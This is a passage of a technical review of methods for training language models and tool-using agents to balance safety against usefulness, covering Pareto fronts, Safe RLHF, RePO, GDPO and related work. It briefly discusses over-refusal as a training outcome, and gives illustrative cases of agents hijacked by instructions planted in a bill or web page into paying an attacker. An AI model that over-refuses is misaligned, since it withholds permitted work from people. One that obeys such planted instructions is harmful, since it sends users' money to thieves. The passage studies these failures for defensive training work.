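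Reinforcement-learning theory gives a different answer if policies may be random. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) reports that, in that case, solving the weighted sum for every weight finds all weakly Pareto-optimal policies, which are those that no other policy beats on every objective. If each policy must be deterministic, this method can miss some, and the paper illustrates this with a problem in which the agent picks one of several options. The same applies to the example above when the developer must pick one of the three versions.

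*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, in average-cost problems, the front lies on the boundary of a convex polytope (a flat-sided shape with no dents) whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. With two objectives, the best policy under any strictly increasing scoring function is a mixture of at most two of these policies.

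The two sides make claims about different sets of policies. The convexity results cover every possible policy, including all mixtures, and assume that someone can find the exact optimum. The criticism of fixed weights is correct for a set of policies that cannot be mixed. But a complicated relationship between parameters and scores makes good policies harder to find without, by itself, making the front non-convex.

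A language model samples its output, so it is already a stochastic policy. In principle, a single model could imitate a mixture of cautious and bold policies by choosing one approach in its first few words of reasoning and keeping to it. However, a model has limited capacity and training time, and training changes it gradually from its starting point, so the few models a developer ends up with may well form a front with non-convex regions.

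Even where the theory applies, choosing the right weight isn't enough to get a particular mixture. At about w = 0.725, the cautious policy, the bold policy and every mixture of the two have the same weighted score, so the reward doesn't favor the mixture the developer wants.

### Changing the weights during training

Lu and colleagues propose two methods to replace fixed weighting. Their simpler method uses hypervolume, which with two objectives is the area of the graph that a set of policies dominates, measured from a reference point. Measured from (0, 0), the cautious and bold policies dominate an area of 0.796, and adding the middle policy increases it to 0.818. Hypervolume therefore gives credit for a policy that no weight would select. Training works as follows:

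1. Compute the usual weighted sum for each rollout, using weights the developer has chosen.
2. Multiply all these rewards by a common factor and update the model.
3. Test the updated model on held-out problems and measure how much hypervolume it adds to the best models so far.
4. Set the factor for the next step to 0.5 + 1.5 tanh(gain), which is 0.5 if there was no gain and approaches 2 if there was a large one.

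The factor multiplies every objective equally, so this "weight adaptation" never changes the ratio between the weights or the slope of the line. With GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation should cancel the factor. Consistent with this, the method beat fixed weights on all three objectives in only four of nine comparisons, which covered three training algorithms and three sets of weights.

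Their other method does change the ratio. At each step, it computes a separate gradient for each objective (the change in the model's parameters that raises that objective fastest). It then increases the weight of objectives whose gradients are large and point the same way as the others, and rescales the weights to sum to one.

Lu and colleagues tested both methods mainly on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model that solved maths problems, with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. With GRPO, the gradient-based method reached an accuracy of 0.836 with answers averaging 650 tokens, while fixed weights gave similar accuracy with 831 to 861 tokens. But in the hypervolume experiments, which used different training settings, one fixed-weight GRPO run reached 0.837 with 650 tokens. The settings may therefore explain much of the apparent gain.

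The weight on brevity quickly fell to about 0.2 because the model easily learned to be brief. The weight on a safety reward could fall in the same way if an agent quickly learns to refuse. This would happen just when utility training started to weaken the refusals. We can't tell from the maths experiments whether it would.

Li and colleagues' ParetoPO trains agents that use tools. It begins with a smoothed version of the hypervolume factor. According to the paper's theory, this stage covers only the policies that some weight selects, even if it explores all the weights. The method then ranks the rollouts in each group instead of using the weighted sum as the main signal. Rollouts that no other rollout dominates get rank 1, those dominated only by rank-1 rollouts get rank 2, and so on. A rollout with a better rank always gets a higher advantage, and the weights only adjust the order within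 a rank.

Li and colleagues used ParetoPO to balance correct answers against the number of tool calls, and report better trade-offs than fixed weights on maths and on questions that require several searches. Ranking rollouts by Pareto dominance might work less well for safety. If one rollout in a group refuses an ordinary task, another completes it while causing harm, and none completes it safely, neither of the first two dominates the other, so both get rank 1. Equal ranks may be reasonable for a slow agent and a fast one, but few developers would want to reward harmful success almost as much as a refusal.

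Research on agents has generally focused on efficiency. *MOAE* (2026) reviews earlier work that optimises pairs of objectives. Its examples of balancing helpfulness and harmlessness come from preference training for language models, and its only example for tool-using agents is ParetoPO.

### Adjusting updates that conflict

Other methods change how each update combines the gradients. When the safety and utility gradients point in nearly opposite directions, a step along their weighted sum can improve one objective and worsen the other. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) looks for a step that improves both by finding the shortest weighted average of the gradients. If that average has zero length, no small step improves all the objectives, and the model is at a Pareto-stationary point. Otherwise, a small step in the direction of that average improves all of them.

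Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* that the smallest gradient has the most influence on MGDA's shortest weighted average, and that it often belongs to an objective that is already nearly optimal. Their method, GAPO, corrects for this by dividing each gradient by its length, or by its squared length, before finding the shortest average. To save memory, it computes gradients only for the model's last layer.

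They tested GAPO on chat responses from a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, using separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives the average reward-model scores on the test prompts of PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human judgements on both qualities. Higher scores are better.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2 |
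| PPO, helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9 |
| PPO, harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5 |
| MGDA with PPO | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6 |
| GAPO, dividing by length | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8 |
| GAPO, dividing by squared length | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2 |

The model trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts. GAPO lost some helpfulness compared with helpfulness-only training but gained far more harmlessness. Because the same reward models supplied both the training rewards and these scores, the gains could partly reflect the model learning their quirks. GPT-4o, used as a separate judge, rated the version that divides by length well ahead of the one that divides by squared length.

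Based on these numbers, choosing at random between the two single-objective models, with equal probability, would give average scores of about 1.2 for helpfulness and 0.6 for harmlessness. That is worse than the starting model on both, and much worse than GAPO. At least in this experiment, the front seems to bulge outward between the extremes, so a dent does not explain why weighted sums might struggle.

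The variant P-GAPO lets the developer state a preference. It divides each gradient by its length, multiplies it by the chosen weight and adds the results. This is still a weighted sum, but its effective weights change as the gradients do. P-GAPO outperformed an ordinary weighted sum of rewards when the weight on helpfulness was 0.4 or 0.6, and did slightly worse when it was 0.2 or 0.8. Both methods outperformed merging the parameters of the two single-objective models, which needs no further training.

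Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, apply a similar idea without reinforcement learning. Their method, RACO, trains on pairs of responses in which annotators have marked one as more helpful and one as more harmless. Each update has four steps:

1. Compute a gradient for each objective, and combine them using the developer's weights.
2. Find the mixture of gradients that would best correct this combined gradient, so that the objective that benefits least does better.
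3. Limit each objective's share of the correction to its share in the developer's weights.
4. Add the correction, up to a fixed fraction of the combined gradient's length, and update the model.

The third step prevents the correction from favouring an objective that the developer considers less important. The researchers found that it helped most with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and less when the weights were balanced.

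RACO was compared with an ordinary weighted sum of losses on questions about potentially harmful subjects, with GPT-5.1 as a judge that put harmlessness first. RACO won more than half the time in 10 of 12 combinations of model and weight, and its win rates across all 12 ranged from 48% to 70%. On the instruction-tuned Qwen model, it won 64% of comparisons when helpfulness had a weight of 0.2, 51% at 0.5 and 53% at 0.8. Against AMoPO, another method that trains directly on preferences, it won more than half the time in 8 of the 12 combinations.

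RACO's theory guarantees that, if training converges, it ends at a point where no small step improves the weighted loss. Training on an ordinary weighted sum aims for the same kind of point. The guarantee therefore doesn't show that RACO finds compromises that weighted sums miss, though RACO may reach a good compromise more reliably.

Stationary points can also be poor policies. For example, an agent that refuses everything is at a stationary point because its advantages are all zero, so these methods have no conflict to resolve. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) greatly reduces the computation needed to find the combined update for models with billions of parameters, but its guarantee also covers only Pareto-stationary points. GAPO and RACO were tested on chat and summarisation, where the model gives a single response, but not on agents that call tools.

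### Training one model for several preferences

With the methods above, a developer who wants several trade-offs usually needs several training runs. A preference-conditioned policy is a single model that takes the desired trade-off as part of its input. One earlier approach put target scores in the prompt, such as one number for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *UC-MOA* that this relies too much on language models' limited ability to interpret numbers.

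One method starts with a library of utility functions, each of which combines a set of reward scores into one number differently. All the functions are increasing, so a better score on any objective never lowers the result. For each response in the training data, the software finds the function that ranks it highest relative to other responses, adds a label for that function to the prompt, and trains the model to reproduce the response. The model then generates its own responses, and the software labels the good ones and trains the model on those too. Users can state how much they care about each objective or rate a few examples, and the software chooses the matching label.

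Cheng and colleagues designed this for personalising chat assistants, with preferences about qualities such as humour and helpfulness. In an agent, an adjustable safety preference could, for instance, make the same model more cautious with payments than with web searches. The developer would have to control the preference label, because a malicious user who could choose it would pick the least safe one, and an attacker might try to plant one in a web page.

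### Making safety gains worth less as the agent gets safer

A weighted sum gives the same credit for raising safety from 50% to 51% as from 98% to 99%. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert argue in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* for a concave function instead, which gives diminishing returns for gains and increasingly heavy penalties for losses. A large gain on one objective then can't easily make up for serious harm on another.

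Consider this score for the three policies, where S is average safety and U is average utility:

$$f(S, U) = U - 15(1 - S)^2$$

The cautious policy scores 0.399, the middle one 0.470 and the bold one 0.300, so this function selects the middle policy, which no weighted sum could select. Near any given policy, the function behaves like a weighted sum in which safety counts 30(1 − S) times as much as utility, which is 6 times at 80% safety, 3 times at 90% and 0.3 times at 99%. The incentive to improve safety is strongest when the agent is unsafe, and it weakens before the agent gives up most of its usefulness for the last percentage point of safety.

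The result depends on whether the developer applies the function before or after averaging across users. The random mixture from earlier has average scores of 0.903 and 0.63, and applying the function to those averages gives 0.488, which beats the middle policy. If the developer applies the function to each user's policy first and then averages the results, the mixture scores only 0.353. A developer who objects to giving some users a much riskier agent therefore needs to apply the function before averaging.

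If a judge labels every rollout 0 or 1 for safety, applying a concave function to each rollout's safety reward has the same effect as changing that reward's weight, because the function has only two possible outputs. Its curvature matters only if the judge gives graded scores or the developer applies the function to averages over rollouts. Binary safety labels can still be used in a reward that isn't a weighted sum, for instance one that gives no credit for completing a task unsafely.

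Smith and colleagues compared their approach with a thresholded one, in which the agent pursues safety up to a set level and only then pursues performance. In BreakableBottles, a simple test problem for agents that should avoid side effects, their agent learned faster than the thresholded one. They also report better safety in some circumstances. These results come from small artificial tasks and don't show how a language-model agent would respond.

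The researchers acknowledge that the developer must put the objectives on comparable scales and choose a zero point for each, since the function treats gains and losses differently. They also note that an agent with many objectives and very conservative settings might never act, and suggest this could sometimes be a useful signal to ask a person. In a language-model agent, this inaction would look like over-refusal.

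A commenter on their essay objected that combining several rewards with a complicated function is still ordinary reinforcement learning with a single, more complicated objective. That is true of the training once the developer has fixed the function. The commenter saw real advantages in keeping the objectives separate, because it lets people inspect each score and change how the system combines the scores while it is running.

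A threshold is easier to explain than a Pareto front, because the developer can state the lowest acceptable level of safety. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) uses thresholds in training, maximising one objective while constraining the others to stay above adjustable minimums.

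## Safety as a constraint with a limit

A threshold such as Agnihotri's removes the need to choose an exchange rate between safety and utility. The developer gives each output a reward for usefulness and a separate cost for harm, sets the highest average cost they will accept, and trains the model to earn as much reward as it can within that limit. In symbols, training looks for the parameters θ that

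$$\text{maximise } J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le 0$$

where J_R is the average reward and J_C is the average cost minus the limit. If the cost is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for any other, a limit of 0.01 means at most one harmful output in a hundred.

### Turning the limit into a penalty

PPO and GRPO raise a single number, so they can't take a limit directly. The Lagrangian method gets round this by adding a penalty with an adjustable size λ, called the multiplier:

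$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \left[ -J_R(\theta) + \lambda J_C(\theta) \right]$$

If a policy breaks the limit, J_C is positive and the objective grows without bound as λ rises, so that policy can't be the minimum. If a policy respects the limit, J_C is zero or negative and the maximum is at λ = 0, where only −J_R remains. The solution is therefore the policy with the highest reward among those within the limit.

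With λ fixed, training maximises R − λC for each output. This is a weighted sum with a safety weight of λ/(1 + λ), so varying λ traces the same front as varying the weight. With a constraint, however, the developer sets a limit on average cost, and training finds the weight by raising λ when the average is above the limit and lowering it when the average is below.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied this method to chat models trained on human preferences. By their account, they were the first to do so. Each round of training went roughly like this:

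1. The current model writes several responses to each prompt. From the second round on, the researchers add prompts that they wrote to attack the model.
2. Crowdworkers label each response safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. They then rank pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
3. A reward model learns to score helpfulness from the first ranking.
4. A cost model learns from the second ranking and from the safety labels, which push its score above zero for harmful responses and below zero for harmless ones.
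5. PPO trains the policy, alternating between updates to the model and updates to λ.

Crowdworkers also agreed with each other more often when they ranked helpfulness and safety separately. Their agreement rate was 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

The two updates in the last step are

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \frac{\eta}{1+\lambda_k} \nabla \left[ L_R(\theta_k) - \lambda_k L_C(\theta_k) \right]$$

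$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha \, \lambda_k \, J_C(\theta_k)$$

where η and α are step sizes, and L_R and L_C are PPO losses computed from reward advantages and cost advantages. (The full rule for θ has an extra term that keeps the model practised on ordinary instructions.) PPO losses have a minus sign built in, so subtracting λL_C pushes the cost down. Dividing by 1 + λ stops the update from growing with the multiplier. The second rule works on the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive, and it estimates J_C from a moving average of the cost model's scores.

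Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned model that gave harmful responses to 53.08% of their evaluation prompts, for three rounds. Crowdworkers judged that the final model, Beaver-v3, responded harmfully to 2.45%. Human judges also preferred its answers for helpfulness, so the safety gain did not come simply from refusing.

They also trained with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights sacrificed one objective for the other, and weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier. This is a little surprising, because if training converges, the final multiplier is itself a fixed weight. The best weight may have fallen between two of the seven they tried, or the changing multiplier may have helped the model during training.

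### How a multiplier overshoots

Suppose a model has two possible answers to a harmful request. The harmful answer has a reward R of 3 and a cost C of +1, and a refusal has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of −1. Their scores under R − λC are 3 − λ and 0.5 + λ, which are equal at λ = 1.25. Training favours the harmful answer when λ is below 1.25 and the refusal when λ is above it.

If the limit on average cost is −0.8, the best policy gives the harmful answer 10% of the time. As with the cautious and bold policies earlier, no fixed weight makes this mixture the single best policy. An adjustable multiplier λ can reach it in principle, because λ rises when harmful answers exceed 10% and falls when they drop below 10%.

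Reaching that balance is harder. The table shows the update rule for λ applied with a step size of 0.2, starting from λ = 1 and 30% harmful answers. At each update, the policy moves 10 percentage points towards whichever answer currently scores higher.

| Update | Multiplier | Harmful answers | Average cost | Policy moves towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 30% | −0.4 | harmful answer |
| 3 | 1.50 | 60% | +0.2 | refusal |
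| 6 | 3.93 | 30% | −0.4 | refusal |
| 9 | 6.69 | 0% | −1.0 | refusal |
| 15 | 2.43 | 0% | −1.0 | refusal |
| 25 | 1.21 | 0% | −1.0 | harmful answer |

The average cost starts above the limit, but the multiplier λ lags behind, so the first three updates make the model more harmful. The multiplier then keeps rising until the average cost is back at the limit, even though the policy started becoming less harmful much earlier. By update 9 the model refuses every time, and λ takes another 16 updates to fall below 1.25. The model's behavior therefore depends on when the developer stops training, since it usually complies at update 3 and always refuses at update 15.

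The step size here is five times the largest that Dai and colleagues used, which exaggerates the swings. A smaller step reduces them, but the multiplier then climbs more slowly and the policy spends longer moving towards harm at the start.

### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

With a limit of 0, the same model could give the harmful answer half the time, because each refusal's cost of −1 cancels a harmful answer's cost of +1. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, two responses cost −10 and +5. The average, −2.5, is within the limit, though the second response is unsafe. They also started training from a model whose average cost was within the limit but whose responses were unsafe nearly half the time. Training on the average cost made it no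 safer.

Their method, RePO, replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so a very safe answer earns no credit to spend elsewhere. In each batch, responses with a cost of zero or less are trained only for helpfulness, and the rest are trained on a mixture of reward and cost. The penalty weight grows with the average of the clipped costs:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \min\left( \lambda_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{mean}\left[\max(C, 0)\right], \; \lambda_{\max} \right)$$

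It can never fall, which rules out the downward half of the oscillation in the example.

Clipping also changes which safe answer training prefers. Suppose the model has a third option, a careful answer with a reward of 2 and a cost of −0.2. With unclipped costs and a multiplier of 2, it scores 2.4 and the refusal scores 2.5, so training prefers the refusal although both are safe. With clipped costs, the careful answer scores 2 and the refusal 0.5, whatever the multiplier. An unclipped cost term can therefore cause over-refusal by rewarding answers for being safer than necessary.

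Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains directly on preference pairs for one objective and then the other. The first two columns of numbers come from Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models, which also supplied RePO's training signal.

| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness | Safe responses, cost model (%) | Safe responses, GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
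| Alpaca-7B | none | – | 43.99 | 23.74 |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | 90.58 | 51.16 |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | 80.72 | 59.50 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | 96.08 | 72.03 |
| Llama3.2-3B | none | – | 41.59 | 21.98 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | 76.74 | 45.91 |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 53.73 | 24.95 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | 91.46 | 68.60 |

RePO was the safest method on both models by both measures. But GPT-4, which judged a different mix of prompts, still rated more than a quarter of RePO's responses unsafe. RePO therefore met the goal of making nearly every response safe only by the cost model's scores.

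### Limits that hold only in the sample

Training estimates the average cost from a limited number of responses, so a model can pass by luck. Repeated updates make this worse, because training favours whatever happens to score well on the available prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this in two stages. During training they constrain the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation, which leaves a margin for error. They then test the finished model on prompts they had set aside, and release it only if

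$$\bar{g} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}} \, t_{1-\delta,\, m-1} \le 0$$

Here ḡ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the costs on m held-out responses, measured relative to the limit, and t is a quantile of Student's t-distribution. If the test fails, the method returns "No Solution Found" and the developer might go back to the original model. The chance of releasing a model whose true average cost is over the limit is then at most δ.

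Suppose the mean is −0.05, the standard deviation is 1 and δ is 0.1. With 400 held-out responses, the bound is about +0.014 and the model fails, but with 1,000 the bound is about −0.009 and the same model passes.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and δ = 0.1, the method never released an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes in a row would happen only about 4% of the time, so this is reasonable evidence that the rate is lower. Chittepu and colleagues also compared their method with Safe RLHF at five limits on a Llama model. Their method met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but they ran each comparison only once.

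The guarantee covers only the average score from a learned cost model, so safe answers can still offset unsafe ones, and a harmful answer that the cost model misses does not count. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on rankings, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used. A ranking loss depends only on differences between scores, so it does not by itself make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts stay like those in the test, but the researchers acknowledge that people may reword requests to get past a model.

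### Replacing or capping the multiplier

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, drop the adjustable multiplier. Their objective has a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is over the limit:

$$\max_\theta \; J_R(\theta) - \lambda \max(J_C(\theta), 0)$$

In the two-answer example with a limit of −0.8, each extra percentage point of harmful answers adds 0.025 to the average reward and 0.02 to the average cost. With any fixed λ above 1.25, the best policy therefore gives exactly 10% harmful answers. The developer needs a large enough λ but doesn't have to find a precise value.

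They prove that if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward, the best policy under this objective earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit and exceeds the limit by at most ε. This holds because the penalty for exceeding the limit by more than ε would be larger than any possible gain in reward. (If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the minimum λ doubles.) With a maximum reward of 3 and an ε of 0.05, λ would have to be at least 60. The researchers instead chose a moderate λ by experiment, so the proof does not cover the models they trained.

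Pandit and colleagues blame much of Safe RLHF's trouble on its cost model, which they found reacted to sensitive words. It gave a score of 0.80, on the unsafe side, to a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith. They replaced it with a classifier trained on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe. On XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with innocent ones that contain alarming words, the old cost model scored 0.07 when judging Safe RLHF's answers, compared with 0.91 for the classifier and 0.89 for human judges. Dai and colleagues, however, had found that using a safety classifier as the cost signal improved harmlessness much less than their combined model did. The two classifiers were trained on different data, which may explain the conflict.

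In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, the new model won about 54% of the time against Safe RLHF on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness, counting a tie as half a win. On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, it gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22, but the new method's own cost model scored the answers. The two methods differ in both cost model and penalty, so these comparisons can't show how much each contributed. The new method still limits only the average cost across answers. Pandit and colleagues argue that limiting the cost of every answer would make training brittle. RePO's results seem to conflict with this, although RePO penalises unsafe answers and does not strictly forbid them.

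Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, keep the multiplier but reduce the machinery around it. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. The method rests on the fact that, with a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy π for a given λ satisfies

$$r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

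where π_ref is the reference model, x the prompt and y the response. The change in a response's probability therefore reveals its combined score. Du and colleagues first train a model on helpfulness pairs, and use its probabilities in place of the reward r. They then train the final model on harmfulness pairs, estimate its average cost, adjust λ within a fixed range, and repeat. This takes two trained models instead of Safe RLHF's three, and most of the experiments fitted on one 96-gigabyte GPU.

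The theory bounds the lost reward and the excess cost, and both bounds shrink with more rounds, more cost estimates and broader data coverage. The bounds apply to a policy picked at random from all the rounds, because training can oscillate and the last policy might come from a bad point.

The practical versions differ from the theory. One fixes λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4, which makes the objective a weighted sum again. The other starts from the λ = 2 model and adjusts λ using Dai and colleagues' cost model. This adjustment improved results in under an hour of training. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, both versions still did worse than Beaver-v3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often elicit common misconceptions, they beat every other method tested.

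### Applying the limit without retraining

All these methods need new training when the limit changes. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces LARA, which leaves the model frozen and applies the multiplier to its outputs. LARA uses the same relation between scores and probabilities that Du and colleagues use. For each λ, the ideal policy multiplies the frozen model's probability for each response by exp((r − λc)/β), then rescales the results to sum to one.

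The average cost under this policy never rises as λ increases, so binary search can find the right λ. The search samples several responses to each of a small set of prompts, scores them once, and tries values of λ until the reweighted average cost meets the limit. In the two-answer example, if the frozen model gives each answer half the time and β is 1, a λ of about 2.35 lowers the probability of the harmful answer to 10%.

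The system then chooses among responses by their score, r − λc. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N complete answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. The paper treats this as matching the constrained solution, but treats using the score to steer the model token by token as only a heuristic. Best-of-N also seems to be an approximation, because picking the top score differs from sampling in proportion to the reweighted probabilities. In the example, λ was calibrated for a 10% chance of the harmful answer. Best-of-N would return that answer only if all N drafts were harmful, which happens 6% of the time with four drafts and 0.4% with eight.

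LARA with best-of-N outperformed the other decoding-time methods tested and came close to models trained directly on preferences. It generates N drafts for each answer, so the extra computation is needed for every request instead of once in training.

### Agents and irreversible actions

Dai and colleagues say their method works only for single-turn conversations, and the four later training methods were also evaluated on single answers to prompts. Du and colleagues mention that agent developers need constraints, but their experiments don't include agents. These results therefore don't show how constrained training works when a model calls tools. The calculations also change in several ways when the harm comes from a single irreversible action.

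Safe RLHF assigns the cost at the last token of the answer. If an agent sends money to an attacker at step 8 and reports to the user at step 10, a cost at the end doesn't show which step caused the harm. Assigning the cost to the payment call is more precise. The general theory of constrained reinforcement learning, which Dai and colleagues summarise, already adds up costs over steps, but it usually discounts later ones. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a harmful payment at step 20 would count for only 36% of its cost, so a developer would probably want to leave costs undiscounted.

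Adding up costs also lets safe steps offset unsafe ones within a single rollout. Twenty harmless file reads at −0.1 each and one fraudulent payment at +1 give a total of −1, which looks safe. Clipping negative costs to zero at each step, as RePO does for whole answers, would prevent this.

Rare harm makes the multiplier λ harder to control. If one rollout in 1,000 contains a harmful payment, a batch of 64 rollouts contains none about 94% of the time. If the limit is one in 10,000 rollouts, λ would fall slightly in nearly every update and jump when a harmful payment appeared, even though the policy had been over the limit throughout.

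The held-out test has a similar problem. If the cost is 1 for a harmful payment and 0 otherwise, a test with no harmful payments has a standard deviation of zero, so the t-test formula adds no margin for uncertainty. An agent could pass after ten clean rollouts. About 3,000 are needed to say with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful payments is below one in 1,000. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that doesn't assume normally distributed averages, but it would need about 1.5 million clean rollouts to support the same claim. Both calculations assume that the test resembles deployment, and an attacker who writes instructions into a web page or an invoice has an incentive to create situations that the test didn't cover.

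Best-of-N sampling can't choose among finished rollouts if the agent has already made a payment in each one. The system would have to generate several candidate calls at the payment step, score them, and run only the best one, or none if all are too risky. This check could also enforce a strict limit on each payment, which a constraint on the average over training can't do.

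## How separate rewards are combined into one update

A developer can set the balance between safety and utility with a weighted sum or with limits. Each update still has to combine a rollout's separate scores into one advantage, and that step can change the balance.

### Different behaviour, identical advantages

Suppose an agent makes four attempts to pay a bill that contains an attacker's instruction. A rollout gets a safety reward of 1 if the agent ignores the instruction and a utility reward of 1 if it pays the bill. (This example and its variations are arithmetic for illustration, not experimental results.)

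| Rollout | Safety | Utility | Sum | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the bill, ignores the attacker | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.73 |
| Stops without paying | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.58 |
| Stops without paying | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.58 |
| Pays the bill and also the attacker | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.58 |

The two refusals and the hijacked rollout get the same advantage, so training discourages refusing as strongly as it discourages sending money to a thief.

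*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) describes the effect of adding rewards before normalising them as a collapse of the reward signal. In its example, two rollouts are each scored on two yes-or-no rewards, so each rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2. There are six possible pairs of totals, but GRPO normalises them to only two results. Equal totals become zero, and unequal totals become −0.71 and +0.71 whether they differ by 1 or 2 (dividing by G − 1 in the variance, where G is the number of rollouts). *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, proves more generally that training can't distinguish rollouts with the same total if it adds the rewards before normalising.

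Two operations lose information here, and they need different remedies. One is adding the rewards, which gives a refusal and a hijack the same sum when both rewards have a weight of 1. GRPO then treats the two outcomes as equally good, but that follows from the developer's choice of weights. Doubling the safety weight changes the sums to 3, 2, 2 and 1, which gives the refusals an advantage of 0 and the hijack an advantage of −1.41.

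Dividing by the standard deviation causes the other loss of information, making a lead of two points look like a lead of one. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues left out the division when training a small tool-calling model. Its accuracy was about the same as with ordinary GRPO, but it never learned the required output format, scoring 0% on format compared with 76% under GRPO.

### The reward with the larger spread has more influence

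When GRPO normalises a sum of rewards, the reward that varies more within the group has more influence on the result. *Two is better than one* (2026), which trains a small model on two rewards, points out that this lowers the weight of the less variable reward by the ratio of the two standard deviations. In its experiments, accuracy peaked early and then drifted down when the two rewards were summed at their original scales, but stayed at its peak when each was normalised separately.

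The standard deviation of a yes-or-no reward depends on how often rollouts succeed. Suppose an agent obeys 1% of injected instructions and completes half its tasks. The standard deviation is about 0.10 for safety and 0.50 for utility, so even with equal weights, utility accounts for most of the differences in combined reward between rollouts. With four rollouts per prompt, the agent obeys no injected instructions in about 96% of groups, and it learns only about utility from those groups.

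The opposite problem can arise when two rewards are negatively correlated. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes how this shrinks the standard deviation of their sum, so dividing by it inflates whatever small differences remain. Agents under attack can easily produce such groups. If every rollout either refuses, earning only the safety reward, or pays the bill but also obeys the attacker, earning only the utility reward, each total is 1. Suppose the judge's graded scores add a little noise, making the totals 1.00, 1.02, 0.99 and 1.01. GRPO turns these into advantages of −0.45, +1.34, −1.34 and +0.45. The update is as strong as one based on a real difference in behaviour, although it reflects only the judge's noise.

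### GDPO normalises each reward separately

Liu and colleagues' method is called group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation, or GDPO. It changes the order of the arithmetic:

1. For each reward, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each normalised reward by its weight and add the results.
3. Normalise these totals across the whole batch of prompts.

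For rollout i, the first two steps give

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k \, \frac{r_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where r_{k,i} is the rollout's score on reward k, w_k is that reward's weight, and μ_k and σ_k are the reward's mean and standard deviation in the group. The batch step stops the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. Runs without it occasionally failed to converge.

In the bill example, the safe payment now gets +1.58, each refusal −0.42 and the hijack −0.73. The batch step then only rescales these values, because each group's totals already average zero. The hijack scores lower than a refusal, as most developers would want.

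The ranking reverses if the group has one refusal and two hijacks. With the same rewards and weights, the refusal then gets −0.73 and each hijack gets −0.42. GDPO discourages the rarer failure more, even if the designer considers the other one worse.

This happens because the difference in advantage between passing and failing on a given reward is w/σ. For a yes-or-no reward that a fraction p of the group passes, σ is √(p(1 − p)), so the difference is 2w when half the group passes and grows as either outcome becomes rarer. With an ordinary sum, the amount of utility that offsets a given loss of safety is fixed, but each reward's influence varies with its spread. GDPO evens out the rewards' influence, but the trade-off between safety and utility then varies from one prompt to the next.

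A hijack can outscore a refusal by a wider margin in larger groups. Suppose a group of 16 contains seven safe payments, one refusal and eight hijacks. With equal weights, the refusal gets −2.87 and each hijack gets −0.74. To guarantee that a hijack never scores above a refusal, the safety weight would have to be more than 1.15 times the utility weight with four rollouts, 2.07 times with 16 and 4.03 times with 64. With summed yes-or-no rewards, any safety weight larger than the utility weight is enough.

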